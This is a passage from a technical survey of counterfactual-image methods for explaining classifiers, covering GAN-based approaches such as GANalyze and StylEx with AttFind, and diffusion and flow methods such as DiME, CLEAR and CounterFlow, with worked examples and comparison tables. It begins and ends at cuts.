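Specialists should see these pictures before anyone discards the unnamed concept, because it may be important. In the bone-marrow data, 409 images show hairy cells, the sign of a rare leukaemia, and 26,242 show ordinary lymphocytes. Huang and colleagues gave both the same label and trained the classifier again. One axis still separated the two cell types with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.86 when the classifier was trained with separate labels.

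## Training a GAN to show one attribute at a time

An attribute that has no name is hard to show with pictures from a dataset, because two animals that differ in their pupils usually also differ in fur, pose and lighting. A generator can redraw the same animal and change only the pupils if it has a separate control for them. The first explanation methods built on GANs used a single control to change everything the classifier responds to.

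### One control for every attribute

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, wanted to see what makes a photograph memorable, a property that people can measure but can't easily describe. They started with two finished networks: BigGAN, which draws pictures of a chosen class from a random latent vector z, and MemNet, which predicts how well people will remember a picture. GANalyze looks for one latent direction θ such that a step of size α along it raises the predicted score by α, whatever the picture:

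minimise E[(A(G(z + αθ)) − A(G(z)) − α)²]

Here G is the generator, A is the network that scores the picture, and E is the average over 400,000 random vectors and step sizes. Training adjusts only θ. The same procedure explains a classifier if a class logit replaces the memorability score.

As α increased, the main object usually became larger, more central and rounder or squarer, while colours became brighter and backgrounds simpler. In a memory experiment, raising α from −0.2 to 0.2 roughly doubled the odds that people recognised a repeated picture. Goetschalckx and colleagues measured seven properties, of which object size was most strongly linked to memory, followed by brightness. But the properties change together along θ, so the experiment can't show which of them people respond to.

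A single direction may also change the score less than intended. If the score rose by exactly α, a plot of the score against α would have a slope of 1. *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) reports slopes for GANalyze of 0.52 for memorability, 0.28 for emotional valence (how positive a picture feels) and 0.27 for aesthetics. Searching for several different directions raised the slopes to 0.90, 1.02 and 0.62. A steeper slope shows stronger control over the score, but each direction may still mix several attributes.

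GANalyze can only edit pictures that the generator drew itself. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, removed this limit with an encoder, a network E that converts a photograph x into a latent vector. Their generator receives this vector together with the classifier output it should produce:

x_δ = G(E(x), f(x) + δ)

where f(x) is the classifier's probability for the photograph and δ the requested change. Training penalises any gap between the requested output and the actual one. It also requires that the generator return the original photograph when δ is 0 and when a second edit reverses the first. A user can then turn δ up like a dial and watch a serious face begin to smile.

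A face recognition network still matched 85.3% of the faces edited for smiling to the original person, and 72.2% of those edited for age. Chest X-rays were harder to edit. For a classifier that detects enlarged hearts, the heart in the image grew as the classifier's output rose, which fits the definition of the disease. But the generator often failed to preserve the shape of the collar bones and the anatomy of the breast, so the original and edited images also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the classifier.

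Singla and colleagues also trained a smile classifier on data in which every smiling face was male, which made gender a shortcut. When they made faces smile less, a separate gender classifier found a change of gender in 35% of them, compared with 8% for an unbiased smile classifier. When they made faces smile more, it found a change in only 12%, compared with 7% for the unbiased classifier. Viewers who had to say whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing chose "smile and gender" only 12.5% of the time. The gender change was subtle and spread over the whole face, and the smile distracted from it. A separate control for gender would have made the shortcut easier to see.

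### Style coordinates

StylEx, the method from *Explaining in Style*, gets its separate controls from the structure of StyleGAN2, a generator that builds a picture over many layers, from coarse layout to fine detail. Each layer has many channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that may, for example, mark where there is hair. Each channel is scaled up or down by a single number, its style coordinate. Together, these coordinates form StyleSpace, which has 9,088 dimensions in the face generator that Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*. Earlier research had found that many of the coordinates control a single attribute, so changing one might open the mouth without altering the rest of the face.

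An ordinary StyleGAN2 starts from random numbers, and its training does not involve the classifier. StylEx changes both. It redraws a photograph x as follows:

1. An encoder converts x into a list of numbers, w = E(x).
2. The system appends the classifier's output C(x) to this list.
3. At each layer, a learned linear map turns the extended list into style coordinates.
4. The generator uses the coordinates to draw a picture x′, which should look like x.

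The second step, conditioning, makes every style coordinate a weighted sum of w and C(x), plus a constant, so training can easily produce coordinates that follow the classifier's output. To edit the picture, StylEx changes one style coordinate directly and leaves w and C(x) unchanged, so the other coordinates keep their values.

### What each term of the loss does

The encoder, the generator and the discriminator train together, while the classifier stays fixed. The encoder and generator minimise

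L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

where L_rec itself has three parts.

| Term | What it penalises | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| L_adv | Pictures that the discriminator recognises as generated | The pictures look blurred or artificial |
| L_reg | Steps of equal size in w that change the picture by unequal amounts | The same step barely alters one picture and distorts another |
| L_rec, pixels | ‖x′ − x‖₁, the difference in pixel values | The redrawn picture shows a different animal |
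| L_rec, perceptual | A difference between x′ and x in the features of a vision network | Textures and outlines blur where the pixel error is small |
| L_rec, encoder | ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁, the difference between the encoder's outputs | The encoder finds different attributes in x′ than in x |
| L_cls | A difference between C(x′) and C(x) | The redrawn picture loses what the classifier responds to |

*Explaining in Style* tested only the removal of the conditioning and L_cls together. The other entries in the last column follow from what the terms measure, though Singla and colleagues offer some evidence that a discriminator is needed. They compared their GAN with xGEM, which uses an autoencoder instead. xGEM's faces were so blurred that the face recognition network matched none of them to the original person.

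A small lesion shows why L_cls is needed. Suppose a retinal photograph measures 256 × 256 pixels and contains one pale spot of 6 × 6 pixels, which is brighter than its surroundings by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the generator leaves out the spot, the average pixel error rises by only 0.5 × 36 / 65,536 ≈ 0.0003, so the pixel term barely penalizes the omission. Making the whole picture too bright by 0.01 raises the error by 0.01, more than thirty times as much.

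L_cls is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

L_cls = Σ_k C_k(x′) ln(C_k(x′) / C_k(x))

If the classifier gives the photograph a probability of disease of 0.9, and the version without the spot only 0.1, then

L_cls = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76

A redrawn picture to which the classifier assigns a probability of 0.85 adds only about 0.01 to the loss. The generator can therefore reduce its loss a great deal by learning to draw the spot. This training requires the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the picture, which an analyst can't compute for a classifier available only through an online service.

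### Searching for the coordinates that matter

A trained generator has thousands of coordinates, and most of them may have no effect on the classifier. A search procedure called AttFind selects those that do. For a target class such as "dog", it works like this:

1. Take a set of pictures that the classifier does not assign to the target class, such as cats.
2. For each picture, turn every coordinate up and then down by a fixed amount, redraw the picture each time, and record how much the target logit changes.
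3. Average these changes over the pictures, separately for each coordinate and direction.
4. If a coordinate raises the average logit in both directions, set its score to zero, because its effect is inconsistent.
5. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
6. Remove every picture whose logit rose by more than a threshold t, because the selected coordinate already explains it.
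7. Return to step 3 with the remaining pictures and coordinates, and stop after M attributes or when no pictures are left.

The printed pseudocode for AttFind keeps looping while fewer than M attributes have been found "or" images remain, but the description in the text implies "and".

Suppose there are four cat pictures, three coordinates and a threshold of 2. Turning coordinate 1 up lowers the ears, turning coordinate 2 up rounds the tips of the ears, and turning coordinate 3 down opens the mouth. The table shows how the "dog" logit changes when each coordinate is turned up or down.

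| Picture | Coordinate 1 (up / down) | Coordinate 2 (up / down) | Coordinate 3 (up / down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 3.0 / −2.0 | 1.8 / −1.4 | −0.3 / 0.2 |
| Cat B | 2.6 / −1.8 | 1.6 / −1.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Cat C | 2.4 / −2.2 | 1.4 / −1.1 | −0.2 / 0.2 |
| Cat D | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.3 | −1.5 / 2.4 |
| Average | 2.0 / −1.5 | 1.3 / −0.85 | −0.5 / 0.7 |

In the first round, the largest average is 2.0, so AttFind selects coordinate 1 in the upward direction. This change raises the logit of cats A, B and C by more than 2, so AttFind removes them, leaving only cat D for the second round. Coordinate 2 now raises the logit in both directions, so its score is zero, and AttFind selects coordinate 3 in the downward direction, with a score of 2.4. That explains cat D, and the search ends with two attributes, lowered ears and an open mouth.

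Removing the pictures that are already explained makes the list more varied. A simple ranking by average would have put the rounded ear tips second, even though the lowered ears already explain the three cats that respond to them. The mouth, which matters for cat D, would have come last.

The search is simple but requires a lot of computation. With 250 pictures and 9,088 coordinates, step 2 needs about 4.5 million edited pictures. Later rounds need no new pictures because they only average the recorded changes again.

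AttFind can miss attributes that the generator produces well. If changing a coordinate raises the logit by 2 in half of the pictures and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average effect is zero in both directions, and AttFind won't select that coordinate unless earlier rounds remove one of the halves. AttFind also changes one coordinate at a time, so an attribute that needs two coordinates to change together may seem unimportant.

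The supplement to *Explaining in Style* lists an open mouth as the top attribute for the cat/dog classifier, followed by dropped or pointed ears, eye circumference and eye shape. Cats can open their mouths too, so the classifier may be using a shortcut here, perhaps because more of the dogs were panting in their photographs. For diseased leaves, the top attributes were the base colour, a rotten tip, spots and blight on the lower part. For retinal photographs, they were exudates, cotton-wool spots (pale, fluffy patches), haemorrhages and clustered exudates. The researchers named these attributes after looking at the edits. Two of the four retinal attributes are exudates, so separate coordinates don't necessarily correspond to separate attributes.

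### Explaining a single picture

The attributes with the largest average effect may not be the ones that matter for a particular picture. The replication study *[Re] Explaining in Style* (Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2022) found the same top four attributes for the age classifier as the original study: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. But in a separate analysis of one person, the top four were glasses, white hair, how much of the neck was covered, and a receding hairline.

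StylEx offers two ways to choose attributes for one picture. Independent selection measures each attribute's effect on that picture separately and shows each of the strongest attributes in its own edited picture. Subset selection looks for a combination that changes the predicted class. It applies the strongest attribute, measures the others again with that change in place, adds the strongest of those, and continues until the class changes. This greedy search avoids testing every combination (1,023 for ten attributes).

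Suppose the "cat" logit of a picture is 2.4 higher than the "dog" logit. Lowering the ears narrows this gap by 1.6, rounding the ear tips by 1.4 and opening the mouth by 0.9. Independent selection would show the edits in that order. But once the ears hang down, their tips are hard to see, so rounding them narrows the gap by only another 0.2, while opening the mouth still narrows it by 0.9. Subset selection therefore combines lowering the ears with opening the mouth, which together narrow the gap by 2.5, enough to change the prediction to "dog".

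Independent selection is easier to read because each picture shows one change. Subset selection is more useful when no single attribute has much effect, as with a leaf in *Explaining in Style* that the classifier labeled healthy only after three attributes had changed. But unless the display also shows each change separately, the reader has to spot several changes in one picture, as with GANalyze.

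### How often ten attributes change the prediction

The flip rate is the share of pictures whose predicted class changes after the edit. *Explaining in Style* measured it on 1,000 randomly chosen pictures per classifier, changing up to ten attributes in each picture. The table compares the full method with two simpler versions, both of which use a standard StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier. One still selects coordinates with AttFind. The other uses an older method that compares each coordinate's values between the classes and never tests how an edit affects the classifier.

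| Classifier | Full StylEx | Standard GAN, AttFind | Standard GAN, older selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Healthy/sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Cats/dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Age of a face | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Gender of a face | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |

On faces, nearly all of the improvement comes from AttFind. Training with the classifier adds less than one percentage point. A generator has to learn to draw glasses, beards and white hair to produce convincing faces, so AttFind can find the attributes that these classifiers use even when the generator was trained without the classifier.

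The training matters for retinal photographs because the standard generator drew only healthy eyes, so no coordinate could add a lesion for AttFind to select. A healthy retina and one with a few exudates are nearly identical in most of their pixels, so a generator can produce realistic retinas without ever drawing an exudate. This is a serious problem in any domain where a small detail decides the class, because the generated pictures can look excellent without it. A quick precaution is to run the classifier on a few hundred generated pictures and check that every class appears about as often as it does among real ones.

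Subtlety explains only part of the pattern. Training with the classifier raised the flip rate by 48 points for wild cats and by 33 for leaves, although lions and cheetahs are easy to tell apart. A standard generator can presumably draw both animals, but nothing in its training encourages it to encode the differences between them in a few separate coordinates. *Explaining in Style* always removed the conditioning and L_cls together, so it is unclear which of them solves which problem.

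Cats and dogs have the lowest flip rate because they differ in so many ways that ten attributes are rarely enough to flip the classification. With 40 attributes, the rate rose to 94%. An edit can considerably narrow a wide gap between the logits without closing it, so a low rate doesn't show that the attributes are wrong. A later section explains why a high rate doesn't prove that an explanation is good.

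### What others could reproduce

Van de Geijn and colleagues had the code for AttFind and the trained weights for the age classifier, but not the training code, which depended on Google's internal software. They rebuilt the network in another programming framework, loaded the published weights and ran AttFind on 250 faces. Their top four attributes matched the published ones, which confirms that the search works as described but doesn't test the training, since they used the original weights. Some details differed. For one face, the original paper gives a probability of 17%, while both the published code and the rebuilt version gave 39%.

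Van de Geijn and colleagues had less success training StylEx from scratch. To save time, they trained on 32 × 32 pixel images of handwritten eights and nines, which took nine hours on one graphics processor. Training was unstable, and the reconstruction error sometimes got stuck and never recovered. One run converged, but its classifier called every digit an eight, so the classifier's output contained no information the generator could use. This left the central claim about training with the classifier untested. They also ran out of time to apply AttFind to the trained model.

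A second replication, also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, got further. Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) wrote their own training code and trained StylEx on three datasets at reduced resolution. They found attributes that people could identify "to a certain degree" and that could change the classifier's prediction. But their pictures were much poorer than the originals, and they warn against comparing the numbers directly.

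They also found that image quality falls as more attributes change. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of generated and real pictures and rises as the two sets become less alike. This casts some doubt on the 94% for cats and dogs, because a picture with 40 changes may look quite unlike a real animal, and the classifier may be responding to that difference.

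The original StylEx model took about a week to train on eight graphics processors, for 250,000 steps at 256 × 256 pixels, and it explains only one classifier. A new domain requires a new generator, and in principle so does a new classifier for the same pictures, because the classifier is part of the loss. StylEx needs no attribute labels, only a classifier and many pictures. The face generator learned from 70,000. The bird dataset is about a sixth of that size, and *Explaining in Style* shows sensible attributes for two species, such as a black belly for Brewer's blackbird, but gives no flip rate for birds. StylEx is unlikely to work for a laboratory with only a few hundred images of a rare cell type.

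### Attributes that the generator mixes, loses or cannot draw

Many style coordinates control a single attribute, but no term in the loss requires it. A coordinate may change two attributes at once, or different attributes in different pictures. Li and colleagues show that directions in a StyleGAN's latent space can also mix attributes. A direction chosen to change the mouth also changed the colour of the face, and one chosen to change the outline of the face also opened the mouth. People notice such mixing on a face, but an analyst who doesn't know which attributes belong together in a microscope image may mistake the mixture for one attribute.

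Reconstruction can also lose detail before any editing. When van de Geijn and colleagues ran new photographs through the published StylEx model, it produced blurred results. If blurring removes fine wrinkles, the classifier may rate the face as younger, and an analyst who compares an edited picture with the original photograph will attribute this effect to the edited coordinate. AttFind's pseudocode compares each edited picture with the picture x, which could mean the photograph. If it does, and reconstruction alone raises the target logit by 1, then a coordinate with true effects of 0.8 and −0.8 appears to have effects of 1.8 and 0.2. Because both are positive, AttFind discards a valid attribute. To avoid this error, analysts should compare edited pictures with the unedited reconstruction x′ and separately report the difference between C(x′) and C(x).

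An attribute that the generator can't draw will never appear in the results, and an analyst can't tell from the results that it is missing. Training with the classifier makes this less likely, since L_cls penalises the loss of anything that affects the classifier's output. But L_cls covers only the overall output. If a classifier responds to both exudates and a faint change in the blood vessels, the generator can match the output by drawing slightly more exudates without changing the vessels. StylEx would then exaggerate the effect of exudates and miss the vessels. An analyst can therefore treat the attributes StylEx finds as candidates but can't conclude that there are no others.

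### Other explanations built on StyleGAN

Li and colleagues avoid the search for a name by choosing the meaning of an edit beforehand. They use existing networks that outline the parts of a face or locate landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. For a latent vector u and a small step α along a direction n, the change in the pixels of the mouth is approximately

α² nᵀJᵀJn

where J contains the derivatives of those pixels with respect to u. Directions with a large value change the mouth, and directions with a value near zero leave it alone. The same calculation for the rest of the face shows which directions leave everything else alone. The directions that satisfy both requirements change only the mouth, and projecting the gradient of the classifier's output onto them gives an edit confined to the mouth.

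Suppose u has three coordinates. The first two change the mouth and the last two change the rest of the face, so only the first changes the mouth alone. If the gradient of the classifier's logit is (0.5, 2, −1), its projection onto that coordinate is (0.5, 0, 0). The classifier responds to the mouth, but much less than the full gradient suggests, because the coordinate with the largest effect also changes the rest of the face.

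This produces edits with a known meaning and works with an already trained generator. But it requires networks that can outline the relevant parts, which are common for faces and rare for cells. It can also find only what the analyst thought to outline, the same limit as with a list of concepts named in advance. A standard generator is a reasonable choice for faces, where training StylEx with the classifier made little difference, but the retinal results suggest avoiding one where the relevant features are subtle.

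Another way to reuse a trained GAN is to train a small network that translates a classifier's activations into the generator's latent space. A new classifier then needs only a new translator, though the explanation still can't show anything the GAN can't generate. CAMP-eXplain-AI's *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) reimplements StylEx in PyTorch and applies it to chest X-rays.

Most newer methods replace the GAN with a diffusion or flow model. An analyst can often start from an existing one instead of training a generator for each classifier. But these models have no StyleSpace, so each method needs another way to change one attribute at a time.

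## Making counterfactual images with diffusion and flow models

A diffusion model edits a photograph by adding noise and then removing it. To make a counterfactual image, it adds enough noise to hide the details but not the overall layout, and the classifier guides each small denoising step towards another class. If the photograph shows a cat on a sofa and the target class is "dog", the pose and the sofa may stay the same, while the face gets a longer snout or rounder pupils.

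In these methods, the classifier gives poor guidance on noisy images, and even on clean ones its guidance can lead to an adversarial example instead of a visible change. Some solutions to these problems add other networks, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the edit come from the classifier.

### The guided denoising step

Let x be the photograph and z_t its noisy version at step t. Adding noise means computing

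z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises. At α_t = 0.64, a pixel with a brightness of 0.5 becomes 0.4 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The diffusion model looks at z_t and predicts the mean μ(z_t) and variance Σ(z_t) of a slightly cleaner picture. To steer the result, the method shifts this mean before it draws the next picture:

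z_{t−1} ~ N(μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t) ∇L, Σ(z_t))

Here N is the normal distribution and ∇L is the gradient of a loss with respect to z_t. The loss is low when the classifier gives the target class a high probability and the picture still resembles x.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced this approach with a method called DiME. It works as follows:

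1. Add noise to the photograph up to step 60 of 200.
2. Apply the guided step 60 times, until no noise is left.
3. Run the classifier on the result. If the class has not changed, increase the weight of the classifier in the loss and start again.

DiME could also stop as soon as the class flips. In a test on faces, this barely lowered the flip rate (from 97.9% to 97.3%), but the average probability of the target class in the successful images fell from 92% to 65%. Stopping early therefore leaves many images close to the border between the classes, where small quirks of the classifier can determine the predicted class.

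### Why noise spoils the gradient

If a classifier was trained only on clean photographs, its output for a noisy image like z_t means little. The gradient also means little, since it only shows how to change that output. Training a new classifier on noisy images would solve the problem, but the analyst would then be explaining the new classifier instead of the original.

DiME cleans the picture first. At every step it runs the diffusion model from z_t down to a clean picture x_t without any guidance, and computes the gradient there. An exact gradient with respect to z_t would have to pass back through all the denoising steps, which takes too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead use the noise formula, in which x_t is multiplied by √α_t, and approximate

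∇L(z_t) ≈ ∇L(x_t) / √α_t

They compared this with simpler alternatives:

| Source of the gradient | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|
| Cleaned picture (DiME) | 97.9% |
| Original photograph, at every step | 70.0% |
| Noisy picture | 19.7% |
| No guidance | 8.6% |

In the last row, adding and removing noise without guidance from the classifier changed its prediction for 8.6% of the faces. Jeanneret and colleagues also mention that pendants and hands come out with a slightly different shape. An analyst should therefore also make an unguided version of each picture and disregard any change that appears in both the guided and unguided versions.

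Cleaning is slow. It takes 60 passes through the model at the first step, 59 at the second and so on, 1,830 in total, which matches the roughly 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues report. FastDiME and most other later methods estimate the clean picture in a single pass:

x̂ = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

where ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise.

DiME works well on faces. On CelebA photographs of 128 × 128 pixels, it flipped 97.6% of a classifier's predictions for smiling and 98.9% for youth. But *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and found that DiME flipped none of the predictions for three pairs of similar animals. Turning a horse into a zebra requires changing much more of the picture than adding a smile does.

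### Avoiding adversarial examples

Computing a classifier's gradient on a clean image doesn't ensure that the gradient will produce a visible edit. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) computed the gradient of an ordinary ImageNet classifier on the one-step estimate of the clean image, and found that guidance from it hardly changed the picture visibly. The classifier's output changed, as with an adversarial example, but a viewer would learn nothing from the edit.

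The method starts at step 100 of 200 and combines two gradients, one that raises the score of the target class and one that keeps the image close to the original. It scales both to a fixed length, so the same settings work for different images and classifiers. The diffusion model receives no class information, which rules out one way it could add class features of its own.

To make the changes visible, Augustin and colleagues add a helper, a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. The gradients of such classifiers tend to follow shapes that people can see. If the helper's gradient is more than 30° away from the gradient of the classifier being explained, the method moves along a compromise direction:

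u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w ≈ 0.87v + 0.5w

Here v is the direction of the explained classifier's gradient, and w is the part of the helper's gradient perpendicular to v, both scaled to length 1. A small step along u always raises the explained classifier's score for the target class. But w comes entirely from the helper and may account for most of the change a viewer can see.

Two later works suggest that the helper has a large influence. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that the two gradients were more than 60° apart in 97.73% of comparisons, so the method used the compromise almost every time. It concludes that the changes can't be attributed to the explained classifier alone. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested the method on a random classifier, whose gradients are meaningless, and found that the helper still supplied meaningful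 directions. Sensible edits from this method are therefore poor evidence of what a trained classifier has learned.

Augustin and colleagues also asked 20 people to judge the images. The participants found meaningful features of the target class in 62.0% of the new method's images, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for two older methods. But one of the older methods works only on robust classifiers, and the new method doesn't use a helper for those, so this result provides little evidence about explanations of ordinary classifiers.

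Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations, from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), needs no helper. It searches for an adversarial example but passes each candidate through the diffusion model before the classifier sees it:

minimise L_class(F(x′), y)

where y is the target class and L_class is low when the classifier chooses it. As *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) explains, the filter F adds a limited amount of noise to x′ and removes it again. This erases fine adversarial patterns, so the search has to find changes that survive denoising, such as a different mouth. A second pass confines the edit to the regions that changed and smooths the transition to the original.

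Some adversarial changes also seem to survive. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, counted a flip only if the edit also changed the answer of a second network trained to imitate the classifier. Under this test, Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations had a flip rate of 26.5% on a hair-colour classifier, and DiME had 20.0%. Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which smooths the classifier's gradients beforehand, reached 92.0%. High flip rates on faces may therefore include many edits that work only on the network they were made for.

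*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* uses the generator in place of the helper. According to Zeng and colleagues, it keeps only the parts of the classifier's gradient that agree with what the diffusion model associates with the class. This removes noise, but it could also remove an unexpected shortcut. For example, if a classifier relies on rulers to detect melanoma but the diffusion model doesn't associate the two, the method would discard the part of the gradient that adds a ruler.

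### Keeping the rest of the picture fixed

A distance penalty discourages unnecessary changes but doesn't prevent them, so several recent methods allow edits only inside a mask. ECED, the method in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), selects small, important regions beforehand and protects the rest during denoising. *MaskDiME* (2026) recalculates its mask from the classifier's gradients as the image is generated, and needs no extra training.

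CLEAR combines a mask with a flow model. Instead of many noisy denoising steps, a flow model learns a velocity, the direction in which to move at each point on the way from noise to an image. Time runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image, and training uses straight lines between the two:

z_t = t · z + (1 − t) · ε

CLEAR starts at t = 0.6 and needs only 20 steps. It works on a compressed version of the photograph, z, which saves computation, though compressing and decompressing alone can alter fine details.

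The classifier may push the picture in a direction that opposes the velocity. CLEAR splits this push into a part parallel to the velocity and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the parallel part. The reduction depends on the angle:

β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1

where u is the classifier's push and v the velocity. If the cosine is −0.25, β is 0.5 and half of the opposing part remains. Zeng and colleagues tested both extremes on a smile classifier. Removing the opposing part completely lowered the flip rate from 99.6% to 95.6%. Keeping all of it left the flip rate unchanged but roughly doubled the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from 2.18 to 4.47, so the pictures were less realistic.

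CLEAR copies the original pixels outside the mask into the final picture. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the mask is in the right place. The mask comes from a saliency map and covers the top 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet. It therefore has the same weakness as saliency maps. If the classifier responds to the overall lighting, an edit confined to 5% of the picture can't show it. CLEAR also keeps only the largest connected region, so when the map marks two separate pupils, the edit may change only one.

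The table shows results that Zeng and colleagues collected for faces (CelebA-HQ, smiling) and two ImageNet pairs, all at 256 × 256 pixels. A lower FID means more realistic pictures. RCSB is a 2025 method that also restricts edits to a region.

| Method | Smile: flips | Smile: FID | Chestnut horse/zebra: flips | Persian/Egyptian cat: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations | – | – | 57.8% | 98.5% |
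| Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations, ℓ1 distance | 95.0% | 3.21 | 47.0% | 85.0% |
| Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations, ℓ2 distance | 95.0% | 6.93 | 81.0% | 97.0% |
| ECED | – | 7.56 | 98.0% | 100% |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 3.04 | 94.7% | 100% |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.51 | 99.7% | 100% |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.18 | 99.9% | 100% |

The ImageNet figures for ECED are from the better of two versions. The newest methods flip the classifier's decision on almost every image, so the flip rate no longer distinguishes them. CLEAR's most obvious advantage is speed, as it runs 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME. On ImageNet, RCSB made more realistic images than CLEAR for all three class pairs tested. None of these datasets contains medical or microscope images.

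### Flowing directly from one class to another

Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, train a flow that starts from a photograph instead of noise. During training, they pair each image with a similar image that the classifier assigns to the target class, such as a cat with a dog in a similar pose. The flow learns the velocity that leads from the first image x₀ to the second, x₁, by minimising

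‖v − (x₁ − x₀)‖² + λ · t · L_class

The second term penalises intermediate images that the classifier doesn't assign to the target class, and this penalty matters more towards the end. One trained model covers every pair of classes. Explaining a new image requires running the classifier only once, to find the starting class.

CounterFlow reached the target class for 99.6% of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 100% of colour photographs (CIFAR-10). FastDiME reached it for only 16% of the photographs and needed about 900 times as much computation per photograph. The digits measured 28 × 28 pixels and the photographs 32 × 32, and Sevellec and colleagues haven't tested larger images.

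This design weakens the link between the edit and the classifier. The flow learns what dogs look like from real images, so it may also change features that the classifier doesn't use to tell dogs from cats. For example, it might make the pupils round simply because dogs have round pupils. Sevellec and colleagues observe that the predicted class usually flips early on the path, and that the remaining steps make the new object more convincing. To find out what changed the prediction, an analyst should look at the image where the class flips as well as the final one.

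### One edit for an image or one direction for many

All the methods so far edit each image separately, and random noise can make the edit differ between runs on the same image. Five runs of DiME on the same face differed by an average perceptual distance of 0.213, compared with 0.044 for an older method that tries to produce varied edits. Repeated runs are useful because a change that recurs is more likely to matter to the classifier. But the analyst still has to look at hundreds of image pairs and decide whether a darker eyebrow in one is the same attribute as a thicker eyebrow in another.

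A latent direction that works for many images avoids this problem, as the style coordinates in StylEx do. Sobieski and Biecek's Global Counterfactual Directions (2024) searches for such directions without the classifier's gradients. Bender and Morik do so with a diffusion autoencoder, which stores an image as two codes. The semantic code, here the output of a general image model such as CLIP, describes the content, and the noise code holds the remaining detail. Changing the semantic code and decoding both gives an edited picture of the same scene.

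If attribute labels are available, the method rotates the space of semantic codes to align its axes with the labels as closely as possible. Otherwise, it uses the directions along which the codes vary most. On synthetic pictures of a small square, two of these directions matched the brightness of the square and of the background, but the other two mixed horizontal and vertical position. A faint lesion in a retinal photograph probably contributes little to the overall variation, so the leading directions could easily fail to capture it. If the general image model doesn't represent the lesion at all, no change to the semantic code will edit it.

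To explain a particular classifier, Bender and Morik first train a linear model w to imitate its answers from the semantic code z. They then move z along one direction v_k until the linear score w · z changes sign:

z′ = z − 2 (w · z) / (w · v_k) · v_k

Suppose the first coordinate represents hair colour and the second makeup, with w = (1, 0.5) and z = (2, 2). The score is 3. Moving 6 units along hair colour gives (−4, 2) and a score of −3. Moving 12 units along makeup gives (2, −10), also with a score of −3. A long enough step along either attribute flips the linear model's prediction, so the flip doesn't show which attribute matters. The length of the step is more informative. A very long step may also leave the range of codes that the decoder can turn into a realistic face.

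The method makes about 12 face edits per second on one graphics processor, compared with 0.01 for DiME. On the stricter flip rate, it scored 42.0% for the hair-colour classifier, about twice DiME's rate but less than half that of Smooth Counterfactual Explorer. Some failures may occur because the linear model only approximates the classifier.

### Edits that come with a name

Text-guided methods use a generator that already connects images with text. TIME, which Jeanneret and colleagues introduced in 2024, edits images with a text-to-image model and treats the classifier as a black box. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, it flipped 97.1% of predictions for smiling and 89.9% for age. But after the age edits, a face recognition network matched only 79.3% of the faces to the original person, compared with 95% or more for the other recent methods.

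The hierarchical-semantics method (2025), also called DiffEx, uses a vision-language model to list attributes and their subtypes, such as "beard" and "goatee". A text-to-image model then applies them to the picture, and comparing the classifier's outputs shows which of them change its output. An unrelated method for microscopy is also called DiffEx.

The analyst does not have to name these edits afterwards, because they already know which phrase produced each one. But the phrase may not describe everything that changed. If a text-to-image model also makes a face older when asked to add a beard, the classifier's output may change because of the wrinkles. Attributes that nobody puts into words are also never tested. This risk is small for faces, because the generator has learned from many captioned photographs, but large for cell textures. Even the medical vision-language model in Huang and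 colleagues' study recognised few terms for bone-marrow cells.

Further training can extend a text-to-image model's vocabulary. *PRISM* (Havaei) describes a version of Stable Diffusion trained on thousands of medical images. A radiologist can use it to remove a named disease or device from a chest X-ray. Radiology suits this approach because so many of its images come with written reports. However, the edited X-ray shows what the generator associates with the disease. It explains a diagnostic classifier only when someone runs that classifier on both the original and edited X-rays.

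Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build a concept bottleneck into the denoising network. Their model, C-VCE, predicts concepts such as "smiling" from the noisy picture, so it doesn't need a separate classifier that can read noise. The user switches a concept on or off, and the model exaggerates the effect of the switch:

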